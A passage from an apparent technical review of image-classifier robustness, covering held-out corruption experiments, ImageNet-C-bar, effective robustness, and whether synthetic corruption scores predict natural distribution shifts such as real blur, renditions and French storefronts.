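The last term, $\lambda$, is also hard to measure because it depends on the correct labels for the new images. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) warns that if $\lambda$ is too large, a classifier from the old source isn't guaranteed to work on the new one. Concept shift raises $\lambda$ because no single classifier can satisfy both the old labelling rule and the new one. Some training methods reduce the divergence by making images from two sources look alike inside a network,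 but *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that this isn't enough for a tight bound.

### Assumptions that would make a list predictive

The Ben-David bound becomes useful if someone can justify assuming that unlisted shifts are similar to listed ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) treats success as dependent on the similarity between the source and target distributions. Dwork, Hu and Shao show that if all the conditions in a family are close enough under a modified version of the divergence, the domain shattering dimension is 1. If similarity matters, a model's accuracy on a held-back corruption should be easier to predict from corruptions that resemble it more closely, for instance perceptually.

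One of the alternatives in *Rural Readiness* is the stricter assumption that the new source is a mixture of the listed ones. Under that assumption, the model's accuracy on the new source can't fall below its worst listed score. For example, a model that is right 80 percent of the time in fog and 70 percent under noise is right at least 70 percent of the time on any collection in which some images have fog and the others have noise. The guarantee doesn't extend to images that have both.

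Listed and unlisted shifts can also share a mechanism even when they look different. For example, the mechanism might be the loss of fine detail, which noise and blur both cause. A model that learned to rely on outlines under noise should also improve under blur, but not when the camera is tilted. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes that certain causal factors in a scene determine the label, and that everything else may vary. Generalisation then requires the training sources together to cover every value of the causal factors, though the proportions need not match those in use. If every training image shows cyclists from the side, adding fog and noise to those images won't supply the view from behind. The theory also assumes that two scenes with different label probabilities never produce the same image, an assumption that thick fog violates.

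An argument from random sampling requires listed and unlisted shifts to come from the same pool, but they don't have to be similar or share a mechanism. Researchers can partly check this by splitting a list at random and testing whether scores on one half predict scores on the other. Because the same people chose both halves, a good result would show only that the list is consistent with itself. Photographs taken under conditions that the list's designers didn't choose are a harder test. If scores on part of the list predict scores on its held-back entries but not on those photographs, the designers drew from a different pool than the shifts that occur when cameras are used.

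## Experiments with corruptions held back from training

Developers mostly raise a model's score on a failure catalogue by training it on altered images. How much the higher score means depends on how much training on one corruption helps with others. Researchers can test this by training a model on some corruptions and measuring its accuracy on others that they held out. The toucan classifier is the extreme case, where training on some corruptions doesn't help with any others, and the best-known early result looked close to this.

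### Two kinds of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. A network trained on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, recognised objects through that noise better than people did. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance (6.25 percent) on uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

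Training on more kinds of image didn't help networks handle noise they hadn't been trained on. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight kinds of image each, one leaving out only uniform noise and the other only salt-and-pepper noise. Each network did well on its eight kinds, but accuracy on the noise left out was between 11 and 14 percent, compared with more than 70 percent for a network trained on that noise.

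The human comparison comes from 82,880 laboratory trials in which people saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then picked one of the 16 classes. People were more robust than three standard networks on every distortion except minor colour changes. One of those networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every picture with strong uniform noise "bottle". People had presumably never practised on these distortions, though they have a lifetime's experience of seeing in rain, through dirty windows and in bad light. Geirhos and colleagues did not measure people on salt-and-pepper noise, so the claim that people handle it about as well as uniform noise rests on an informal comparison.

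Later work qualified the result. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean photographs and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. They tuned the strength of the noise. On the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that aren't noise, accuracy rose from 42.3 to 47.1 percent, while accuracy on clean images barely changed.

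They also pointed out that the 2018 experiments used far stronger noise. Geirhos and colleagues cut the contrast to 30 percent before adding uniform noise. At its widest setting, that noise is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a full-contrast image with pixel values from 0 to 1 (ignoring values cut off at black and white), compared with 0.38 for the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The training procedures also differed, so noise strength may not be the whole explanation.

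Noise training improves accuracy on other corruptions too, but by much less. The averages that Rusak and colleagues report imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from about 27 to about 59 percent, a gain of 32 points, compared with about 5 points on the other corruptions. When they matched the training more closely to the test by using the same five noise strengths as ImageNet-C, accuracy on noise rose further, to about 65 percent, but accuracy on the other corruptions was 45.2 percent, lower than with the earlier training.

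They also trained a model on speckle noise, one of the four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for validation. This raised accuracy on the full list from 39.2 to 46.4 percent, higher than nearly every earlier method. A developer can therefore follow the rule against training on the 15 test corruptions and still gain about seven percentage points by training on a corruption that closely resembles three of them.

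### Why noise training can make fog worse

Training on one corruption can make a model worse at handling another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked for the reason in spatial frequency. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it has proportionally more fine detail than a photograph. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

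For a corruption $c$ and an image $x$, the change is $c(x)-x$. If $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, the share of the change that is high-frequency is

$$\frac{\|H(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2}.$$

Yin and colleagues found that noise training tended to help with corruptions where this share is large and to hurt where it is small. The table gives percent accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For the last column, Yin and colleagues trained a separate model for each row on all the other corruptions they could generate, at the same severity as the test.

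| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise in training | All other corruptions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 93 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 90 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 94 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 91 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 90 |

Noise training raised average accuracy across all 15 corruptions from 77 to 83 percent. But mCE, with the ordinary model as the reference, fell only from 100 to 98, because the error rate nearly tripled in fog and more than doubled under low contrast. Adversarial training can have a similar side effect. Rusak and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1 percent on ImageNet-C, ten points below the ordinary one, and that fog and contrast were among the corruptions where accuracy fell most.

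Yin and colleagues checked their explanation by adding noise of one frequency at a time to test images. The ordinary model was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained model was much more robust to high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the lowest ones, as expected if it had learned to ignore fine detail and rely on broad shapes.

Yin and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit the frequency explanation. They trained a model on "fog noise", a random pattern with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption, and accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. If frequency were all that mattered, accuracy should have risen. They suspect that a model can learn to ignore fine grain because photographs contain little of it, but can't do the same with low frequencies, which make up most of the picture. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo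 (2023) later found, in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. So "noise training helps with fine-grained corruptions" is a reasonable rule of thumb for the models Yin and colleagues tested, but may need checking for others.

Geirhos and colleagues held one distortion back from training, and accuracy on it was 11 to 14 percent. Yin and colleagues did much the same with each of 13 corruptions in turn, and average accuracy on the one held back rose from 76 to 92 percent. Impulse noise is very similar to salt-and-pepper noise, yet accuracy on it reached 90 percent. Yin and colleagues used milder corruptions than Geirhos and colleagues, and when they held back impulse noise, shot noise and speckle noise were still in the training images. Accuracy on fog rose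 by less than a percentage point, perhaps because no other corruption on the list is so similar to it, or perhaps because it was already 90 percent. Since accuracy on an unseen corruption can be anywhere from very low to nearly perfect, saying that a model was tested on one means little without saying how different it was from the corruptions in training.

### A distance between alterations

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how new a held-back corruption is to a model. They first trained models on CIFAR-10 with various simple transforms, none of them motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Models trained on colour changes did no better than the baseline, while models trained on geometric changes did much better. The training program overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and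 slightly shifted copies laid over one another look like a blur, so the models trained on geometric changes had already seen something very like motion blur.

To measure resemblance in general, they took a network trained in the ordinary way and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. Let $\hat f(x)$ be that list for image $x$. They describe a transform $t$ by how far it moves the list on average, over a fixed sample of images $\mathbb{D}_S$:

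$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in \mathbb{D}_S}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right].$$

Two transforms are alike if their values of $f$ are close, even if the programs behind the transforms have nothing in common. Laugros and colleagues instead group corruptions by an overlapping score.

A training scheme produces many different alterations, so Mintun and colleagues had to decide how to compare a whole scheme with one corruption. The obvious choice is the distance between the two averages, but it predicts badly. They showed this by training on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reducing the share of impulse noise. The distance between averages grew steadily, yet the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none was left. A few examples are apparently enough for a network to learn from. They therefore used the minimal sample distance, which depends only on the closest alteration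 in a large sample:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}\sim p_a}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\|.$$

Here $p_a$ is the distribution of alterations used in training, $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 of them, and $p_c$ is the distribution of the test corruption, such as all the fog patterns the fog program can make. If three sampled alterations lie at distances 9, 7 and 2 from the average fog, the minimal sample distance is 2, and adding a thousand more alterations at distance 9 doesn't change it.

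They then took nine basic transforms, five geometric and four involving colour, and formed every subset, which gives $2^9=512$ training schemes. For each scheme they trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, measured its error on the 15 standard corruptions, and compared the errors with the distances. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and highest for impulse noise (0.90). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Using a different network to compute the distances gave broadly similar results.

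The 512 schemes are all subsets of the same nine transforms, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. One of the transforms, solarize, adds bright pixels much as impulse noise does, and including it lowered both the distance to impulse noise and the error on it. A correlation between distance and error could therefore come largely from whether a scheme includes solarize. Larger subsets also tend to contain a transform close to any given corruption, but they might lower error simply because they are varied.

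Another experiment separates the effect of resemblance to the test corruptions from the effect of variety fairly well. Mintun and colleagues generated 100,000 alterations with AugMix, a method that applies chains of simple transforms to copies of a photograph and blends the results, and then trained models on fixed subsets of them. Models trained on about 1,000 randomly chosen alterations did as well as those trained with the full method, which normally produces around five million. Models trained on about 100 alterations chosen for their closeness to the test corruptions did slightly better than the full method. Choosing the most distant alterations instead lowered accuracy by about five points. All the subsets came from the same program, so variety alone does not easily explain the difference.

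### ImageNet-C-bar

If a method's score depends partly on resemblance to the test list, it should drop on a list chosen to be unlike the original. Mintun and colleagues built such a list, called ImageNet-C-bar. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, at ten severities each, keeping the pictures recognisable to people. A program then assembled 100,000 candidate lists from these, each with ten corruptions at five severities, and kept only those on which an ordinary model's average error was within 1 percent of its error on ImageNet-C. Without that condition, a search for corruptions unlike the originals would probably just have found the harshest ones.

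The program scored each candidate list by how far its entries lie, on average, from their nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C:

$$d(C_{\text{new}},C_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C_{\text{new}}}\left[\min_{c'\in C_{\text{old}}}d(c,c')\right].$$

The ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance make up the new list. They include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric waves, sparkles, and the wavering distortion of light through water. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any training method performed, so they didn't pick corruptions to make particular methods perform badly.

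The experiments tested seven training methods, all on ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of the image. AutoAugment uses a mixture of transforms that a search program selected for accuracy on clean images. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of paintings, and ANT is the adversarial noise training that Rusak and colleagues developed. DeepAugment passes each photograph through a network that reproduces images, and disturbs the network's inner layers as it does so. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) lists zeroing, negating and transposing among the disturbances. The other two methods are AugMix and AugMix combined with DeepAugment.

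An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels 58.1 percent of the images in ImageNet-C and 57.7 percent of those in ImageNet-C-bar. The table shows by how many percentage points each method lowers those error rates.

| Method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
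| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

The figures for ANT and the two versions of DeepAugment are approximate, because those models came ready-made with somewhat different training settings.

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on the new list of corruptions AugMix keeps three fifths of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. ImageNet-C is still a fair guide to rank. Among the eight models, including the ordinary one, 24 of the 28 pairs come out in the same order on both lists. ImageNet-C is a worse guide to how much a method will help, since the share of the gain kept on the new list ranges from 13 to 65 percent.

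The averages on the new list also make the methods look better than they are. For DeepAugment with AugMix, three of the ten corruptions account for 85 percent of the total gain: a speckled pattern called blue noise, stripes at a single frequency, and the concentric waves. Error on the other seven falls by only 2 points on average. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue noise is conceptually similar to the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, and that its large measured distance may be a failure of their measure. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost the same average error as the ordinary model.

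The new list isn't harder in general. Mintun and colleagues checked this with five models whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, such as a different architecture or much more training data. These models' error rates changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from the old list to the new one, and three of the five did better on the new list. All seven augmentation methods did worse on it, by 0.7 to 7.3 points.

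That control doesn't fully explain why the augmentation methods lost some of their advantage. Researchers tend to publish methods that do well on the standard benchmark, and methods selected this way usually do a little worse on the next one. AutoAugment was tuned for clean accuracy instead, and it lost the least. Resemblance to the benchmark's corruptions is still the better explanation for Patch Gaussian, which adds noise and loses nearly all its advantage on corruptions other than noise. Both explanations give reason to expect weaker results on a new set of corruptions than on the benchmark.

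Newer results only partly fit this pattern. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports mCE on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. Compared with a plain ResNet-50, TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen transform to each picture, lowers mCE by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C and 3.9 on ImageNet-C-bar, much as Mintun and colleagues would predict. But AugMix lowers it by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs with blended labels, lowers it by 5.0 and 8.0. These are points of mCE, not of error, so they can't be compared exactly with the earlier results. Still, a blend of two photographs doesn't look much like a checkerboard or a sparkle. Siedel and colleagues credit Mixup with making a model respond more smoothly to changes in its input, and that benefit wouldn't require the training images to resemble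 the test corruption.

Yang and colleagues' own method, which favours the parts of a network whose outputs change least under corruption, fits the older pattern. Added to a model trained with AugMix, it lowers mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raises it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar, so testing on ImageNet-C alone would have shown only the improvement.

### How new are the held-back corruptions?

Mintun and colleagues recommended splitting corruptions into training, tuning and test sets, as with any other data, and making the sets dissimilar. Some researchers now do something close to this. Siedel and colleagues, for instance, test on the C-bar versions of their datasets as well as the standard ones. Others still hold back corruptions that closely resemble those used in training.

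Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, trained small "teacher" networks on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. They then trained "student" networks, using only clean pictures, to organise those pictures internally as the teacher did. With teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and students on the harder CIFAR-100, average accuracy over clean and corrupted images rose by about 4.5 points. The result is interesting as a transfer of robustness between networks, but it is a weak test of unfamiliar corruptions because the four held-back types are ImageNet-C's own validation corruptions, which Mintun and colleagues had warned are too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

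*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an add-on of the same name for driving models that combine the views from a car's six cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above. The add-on predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's own movement, then corrects the prediction with whatever it can use from the current images, which may be damaged. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues trained it on five disturbances and tested it on five others. They describe how they made each one, so readers can judge how closely the test disturbances resemble the training ones.

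| Held back | Nearest disturbance in training | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Bright | Same operation, multiplying pixel values by a number below 1 instead of above it |
| Camera crash | Frame lost | Some views go black, or show another camera's picture |
| Snow | Fog | Both reduce contrast; snow adds flakes |
| C&W attack | FGSM and PGD attacks | All compute small pixel changes designed to mislead the model |
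| Gaussian noise | None | No close relative |

Four of the five held-back corruptions resemble one used in training, so the exception, Gaussian noise, is the most informative test. With the map-making model LSS, RESBev raised the overlap between predicted and true vehicle positions under noise from 8.6 to 28.3 percent, close to the 33.0 percent that LSS scores on clean images. The average overlap was 29.0 percent over the corruptions used in training and 28.8 percent over those held back, which at first sight is nearly perfect transfer.

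Average scores with RESBev are oddly similar across fog, snow, darkness, brightness, noise and both camera faults, all falling between 28.2 and 28.4. An ablation by Zhuo and colleagues suggests why. On the training disturbances, the prediction step alone, without the correction from the current images, scores 26.7, compared with 29.0 for the full method. RESBev seems to handle noise largely by relying less on the noisy image, rather than by learning to see through the noise. That is sensible for a car and should work for many kinds of damage, but Zhuo and colleagues note that prediction from the past can't anticipate a car that suddenly drives into the scene. The protection is also limited, since SimpleBEV, a stronger map-making model, scores 55.7 on clean images but only 33.1 on the held-back disturbances with RESBev's help.

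### From one program's output to another's

These experiments give good evidence that robustness transfers between similar corruptions, but much weaker evidence that it transfers to dissimilar ones. They also require knowing exactly what a model was trained on, which is rarely possible for web-scale models. LAION-C was meant to get around this problem. However carefully researchers choose the held-back corruptions, they are still generated by a program from clean photographs, like those used in training.

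Researchers disagree about whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural shifts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the studies may conflict because some use corruptions that resemble their real images more closely than others do. That is plausible, but the distance measure they propose can't easily test it, because computing $f(t)$ requires the same picture with and without the change. Adding synthetic fog to a photograph of a cyclist gives both versions, but a photograph taken in real fog usually has no clear version with the same cyclist in the same place.

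## Synthetic corruptions as predictors of natural shifts in photographs

A natural photograph has no clean version to compare it with, but people can still label it. Researchers can therefore score many models on both a corruption suite and a set of natural photographs, and check whether the same models do well on both. The result depends heavily on which scores they correlate. Raw accuracies nearly always rise together, but that could happen even if corruptions had nothing in common with natural shifts.

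### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared in-distribution accuracy with accuracy under shift for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each pair of test sets they plotted one point per model. They stretched both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0 and 100 percent. On most shifts the points fell close to a straight line:

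$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}})+b.$$

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test set | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, new photographs collected in much the same way | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic brightness | 0.940 |
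| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a repeat of ImageNet's own collection process | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the rest |

Training a model for longer, on more data or with other settings moved it along the line. The Ben-David bound would have allowed the points to scatter over a wide band. Someone choosing between ordinary models can use in-distribution accuracy as a guide, because the model with the higher accuracy will usually do better under the shift too.

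It is bad news for anyone who wants to defend a failure catalogue with a raw correlation. Let $r_F$ be the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy in synthetic fog, and $r_N$ the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on new photographs. The correlation between the fog scores and the new-photograph scores then can't be lower than

$$r_F\,r_N-\sqrt{(1-r_F^2)(1-r_N^2)}.$$

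For the fog and CIFAR-10.1 rows of the table, this comes to about 0.98, assuming both fits hold for the same models. Fog scores would predict the new-photograph scores almost perfectly even if fog shared nothing with whatever makes the new photographs harder. Both scores track how good the model is in general, which in-distribution accuracy already measures without any corruptions.

Miller and colleagues found no such line for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, or for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples in which models have to spot tumours. Its test samples come from a hospital not in the training data, with different staining and imaging. Models that were right 95 percent of the time on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, the same as guessing, to 95 percent on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread, though strong data augmentation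 reduced it a lot.

The two accuracies can even be negatively correlated. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that this can happen when noisy training data is combined with nuisance features (details irrelevant to the label). They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's shifted error under these conditions. The correlation probably reverses because a model can fit mislabelled examples only by relying on irrelevant details, which does little harm on familiar images but much more once a shift changes those details. A team with messy labels therefore shouldn't assume that its most accurate model is also the most reliable under shift.

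### Effective robustness

To find out whether corruption scores carry any information of their own, researchers first have to remove the part that clean accuracy already predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for 204 ImageNet models in 213 test settings. They took 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet alone and with no special effort at robustness, and fitted a line between clean and shifted accuracy. They used log-odds instead of the probit, which makes little difference:

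$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a\log\frac{x}{1-x}+b.$$

Here $x$ is a model's clean accuracy and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that a standard model with that clean accuracy would have. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is whatever it achieves beyond this:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

In the invented example below, $a=1$ and $b=-\log 2$, so the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right. A model with a clean accuracy of 80 percent has odds of 4 to 1, which the shift reduces to 2 to 1, or an accuracy of 66.7 percent.

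| Invented model | Clean accuracy | Expected under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard | 80.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| B, which is A retrained with noise | 75.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | +5.0 |
| C, standard but larger | 90.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0 |

B is the only model with any effective robustness, but it is the least accurate of the three on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that a training method causes. For B this is 65.0 − 66.7, or −1.7 points, so retraining made it less accurate on those images. Adversarial training had a similar effect on real models. It gave versions of ResNet-50 an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on hard video frames, but lowered their accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

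Someone buying a camera system should choose C. Effective robustness is instead the right quantity for testing whether performance on corruptions correlates with performance on natural photographs for reasons other than general model quality.

### Corruptions against seven natural test settings

Taori and colleagues used seven natural shifts. Four are new collections of images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects in odd positions and against varied backgrounds), and single frames from two video datasets. Two more use the same video frames but count a model as right only if it also labels all the similar neighbouring frames correctly. The last is ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. For each non-standard model, they computed effective robustness on each synthetic and each natural shift and correlated the two. The table shows part of the result.

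| Synthetic shift | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

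The video columns are for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the better labelled of the two video datasets. No synthetic shift correlates highly with all the natural ones. Robustness to JPEG compression predicts stability between neighbouring frames very well but does not predict robustness on ObjectNet. Models that did better than expected in synthetic fog tended to do worse than expected on neighbouring frames.

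The zero for ObjectNet is harder to discount than the low figures for ImageNetV2 or the results for ImageNet-A. Hardly any model had more than two points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little for a corruption score to predict, and differences that small are hard to tell from chance. The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. As a result, models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to zero, while above that level each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

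Small technical choices also affect these correlations. The table's figures for individual corruptions come from the public ImageNet-C files, which are lightly compressed. When Taori and colleagues applied their own version of the brightness corruption in memory, avoiding that compression, its correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11. The drop may be due to the missing compression or to differences in their code, but in either case the finding that brightness predicts ObjectNet moderately well is shaky.

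Even when accuracy under a corruption correlates well with accuracy under a natural shift, training on the corruption does not necessarily improve robustness to the shift. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and stability on video. Taori and colleagues controlled for clean accuracy, used a more carefully cleaned set of videos, and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. One of their models, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost only 1 point of accuracy under that corruption, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. On video, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary model.

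More varied training data did sometimes help. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. But a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had slightly negative effective robustness.

### Real blur, paintings and French storefronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the gap between synthetic and natural shifts, citing an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper. Two of the new test sets they collected support their case. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 Flickr photographs found by searching for an ImageNet class name together with the word "blurry". ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives error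 rates in percent for versions of ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean ImageNet | Synthetic blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| Ten times the labelled data | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
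| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 |

Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs, and adversarial training hurt on both. The rank correlation between results on synthetic and real blur is above 0.95 across the nine versions of ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. This excludes their larger network, ResNet-152, because its four blur figures average 72 but the listed average is 58, probably because someone copied in scores relative to AlexNet. General model quality can't explain the correlation, since DeepAugment with AugMix beats ordinary training by seven points on real blur even though it does slightly worse on clean images.

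The size of the gain transfers less well than the ranking. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error on synthetic blur by 20 points but the error on real blur by only 7. AugMix alone lowers them by 11 and about 4 points. In both cases, the synthetic gain is nearly three times the real one. Because this comparison tests synthetic blur only against real blur, it is good evidence that the blur programs are realistic enough to rank models, but it does not show what blur scores predict about anything else.

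ImageNet-R is the more interesting case because it contains paintings and other renditions, which synthetic corruptions don't produce. Augmentation lowered the error by up to 10.7 points, while ten times as much labelled data lowered it by 1.1, roughly the reverse of what Taori and colleagues found on natural shifts. They later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their comparison and largely confirmed the result. DeepAugment with AugMix gave a ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, although DeepAugment gave none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation between corruption robustness and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35 over all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among those made robust by methods other than adversarial training or extra data. Dünkel and colleagues point out that ImageNet-R pictures also differ from photographs in shape and perspective,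 so a good score on them doesn't show which change a model has learned to handle.

The other two test sets in *The Many Faces of Robustness* are evidence against its optimism. In StreetView StoreFronts, a model classifies photographs of storefronts into 20 types of business, such as bakery, bank and pharmacy. The 200,000 training images come from the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 and were taken with one newer camera system. Each further test set changes only one factor.

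| Training | Same conditions | Older camera | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |

Error more than doubled on photographs of shops in France, compared with those from the training countries. AugMix lowered the French error by 1.3 points, but it also lowered error in the training countries by about half as much. DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-R, raised the French error. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that French shops differ in architecture and design, which none of the augmentations they tried imitates. As far as anyone reports, the French images are as sharp and well lit as the others, so an engineer looking for damaged pictures would find nothing wrong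 with them.

DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing photographs, varies the garment's size in the image, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. An ordinary ResNet-50's average precision fell from 77.6 on familiar conditions to 55.1 across the eight changed ones, where no method scored above 58.3. Erasing rectangles from training images to imitate hidden objects raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6, about the same small gain as on familiar images.

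Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method helps with every shift and that researchers should test on several shifts at once. Their data support both conclusions. They also call their results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong unless the claim is limited to blur and artistic style.

### Resemblance as an explanation

Most of these results fit the proposal by Mintun and colleagues that a gain on a synthetic corruption carries over to a natural shift when the two are perceptually similar. Synthetic blur resembles real blur, and AugMix and DeepAugment disturb texture, which is also altered in a painting or an embroidered toucan. Neither method produces anything that resembles a French shopfront. On this account, Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues were both right about the photographs they studied, and the mistake was to treat "natural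 shift" as one thing that corruption scores either predict or don't.

Some of Taori and colleagues' less quoted results also fit. On the second video dataset, drawn from YouTube, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate than an ordinary one, and training on pixelated images added 2.0 points. Online video is compressed and often low in resolution, so one would expect these corruptions to be relevant. But training on grey images gave the largest effective robustness on this dataset, 6.9 points, even though YouTube clips are mostly in colour. It raised accuracy by only 1.8 points.

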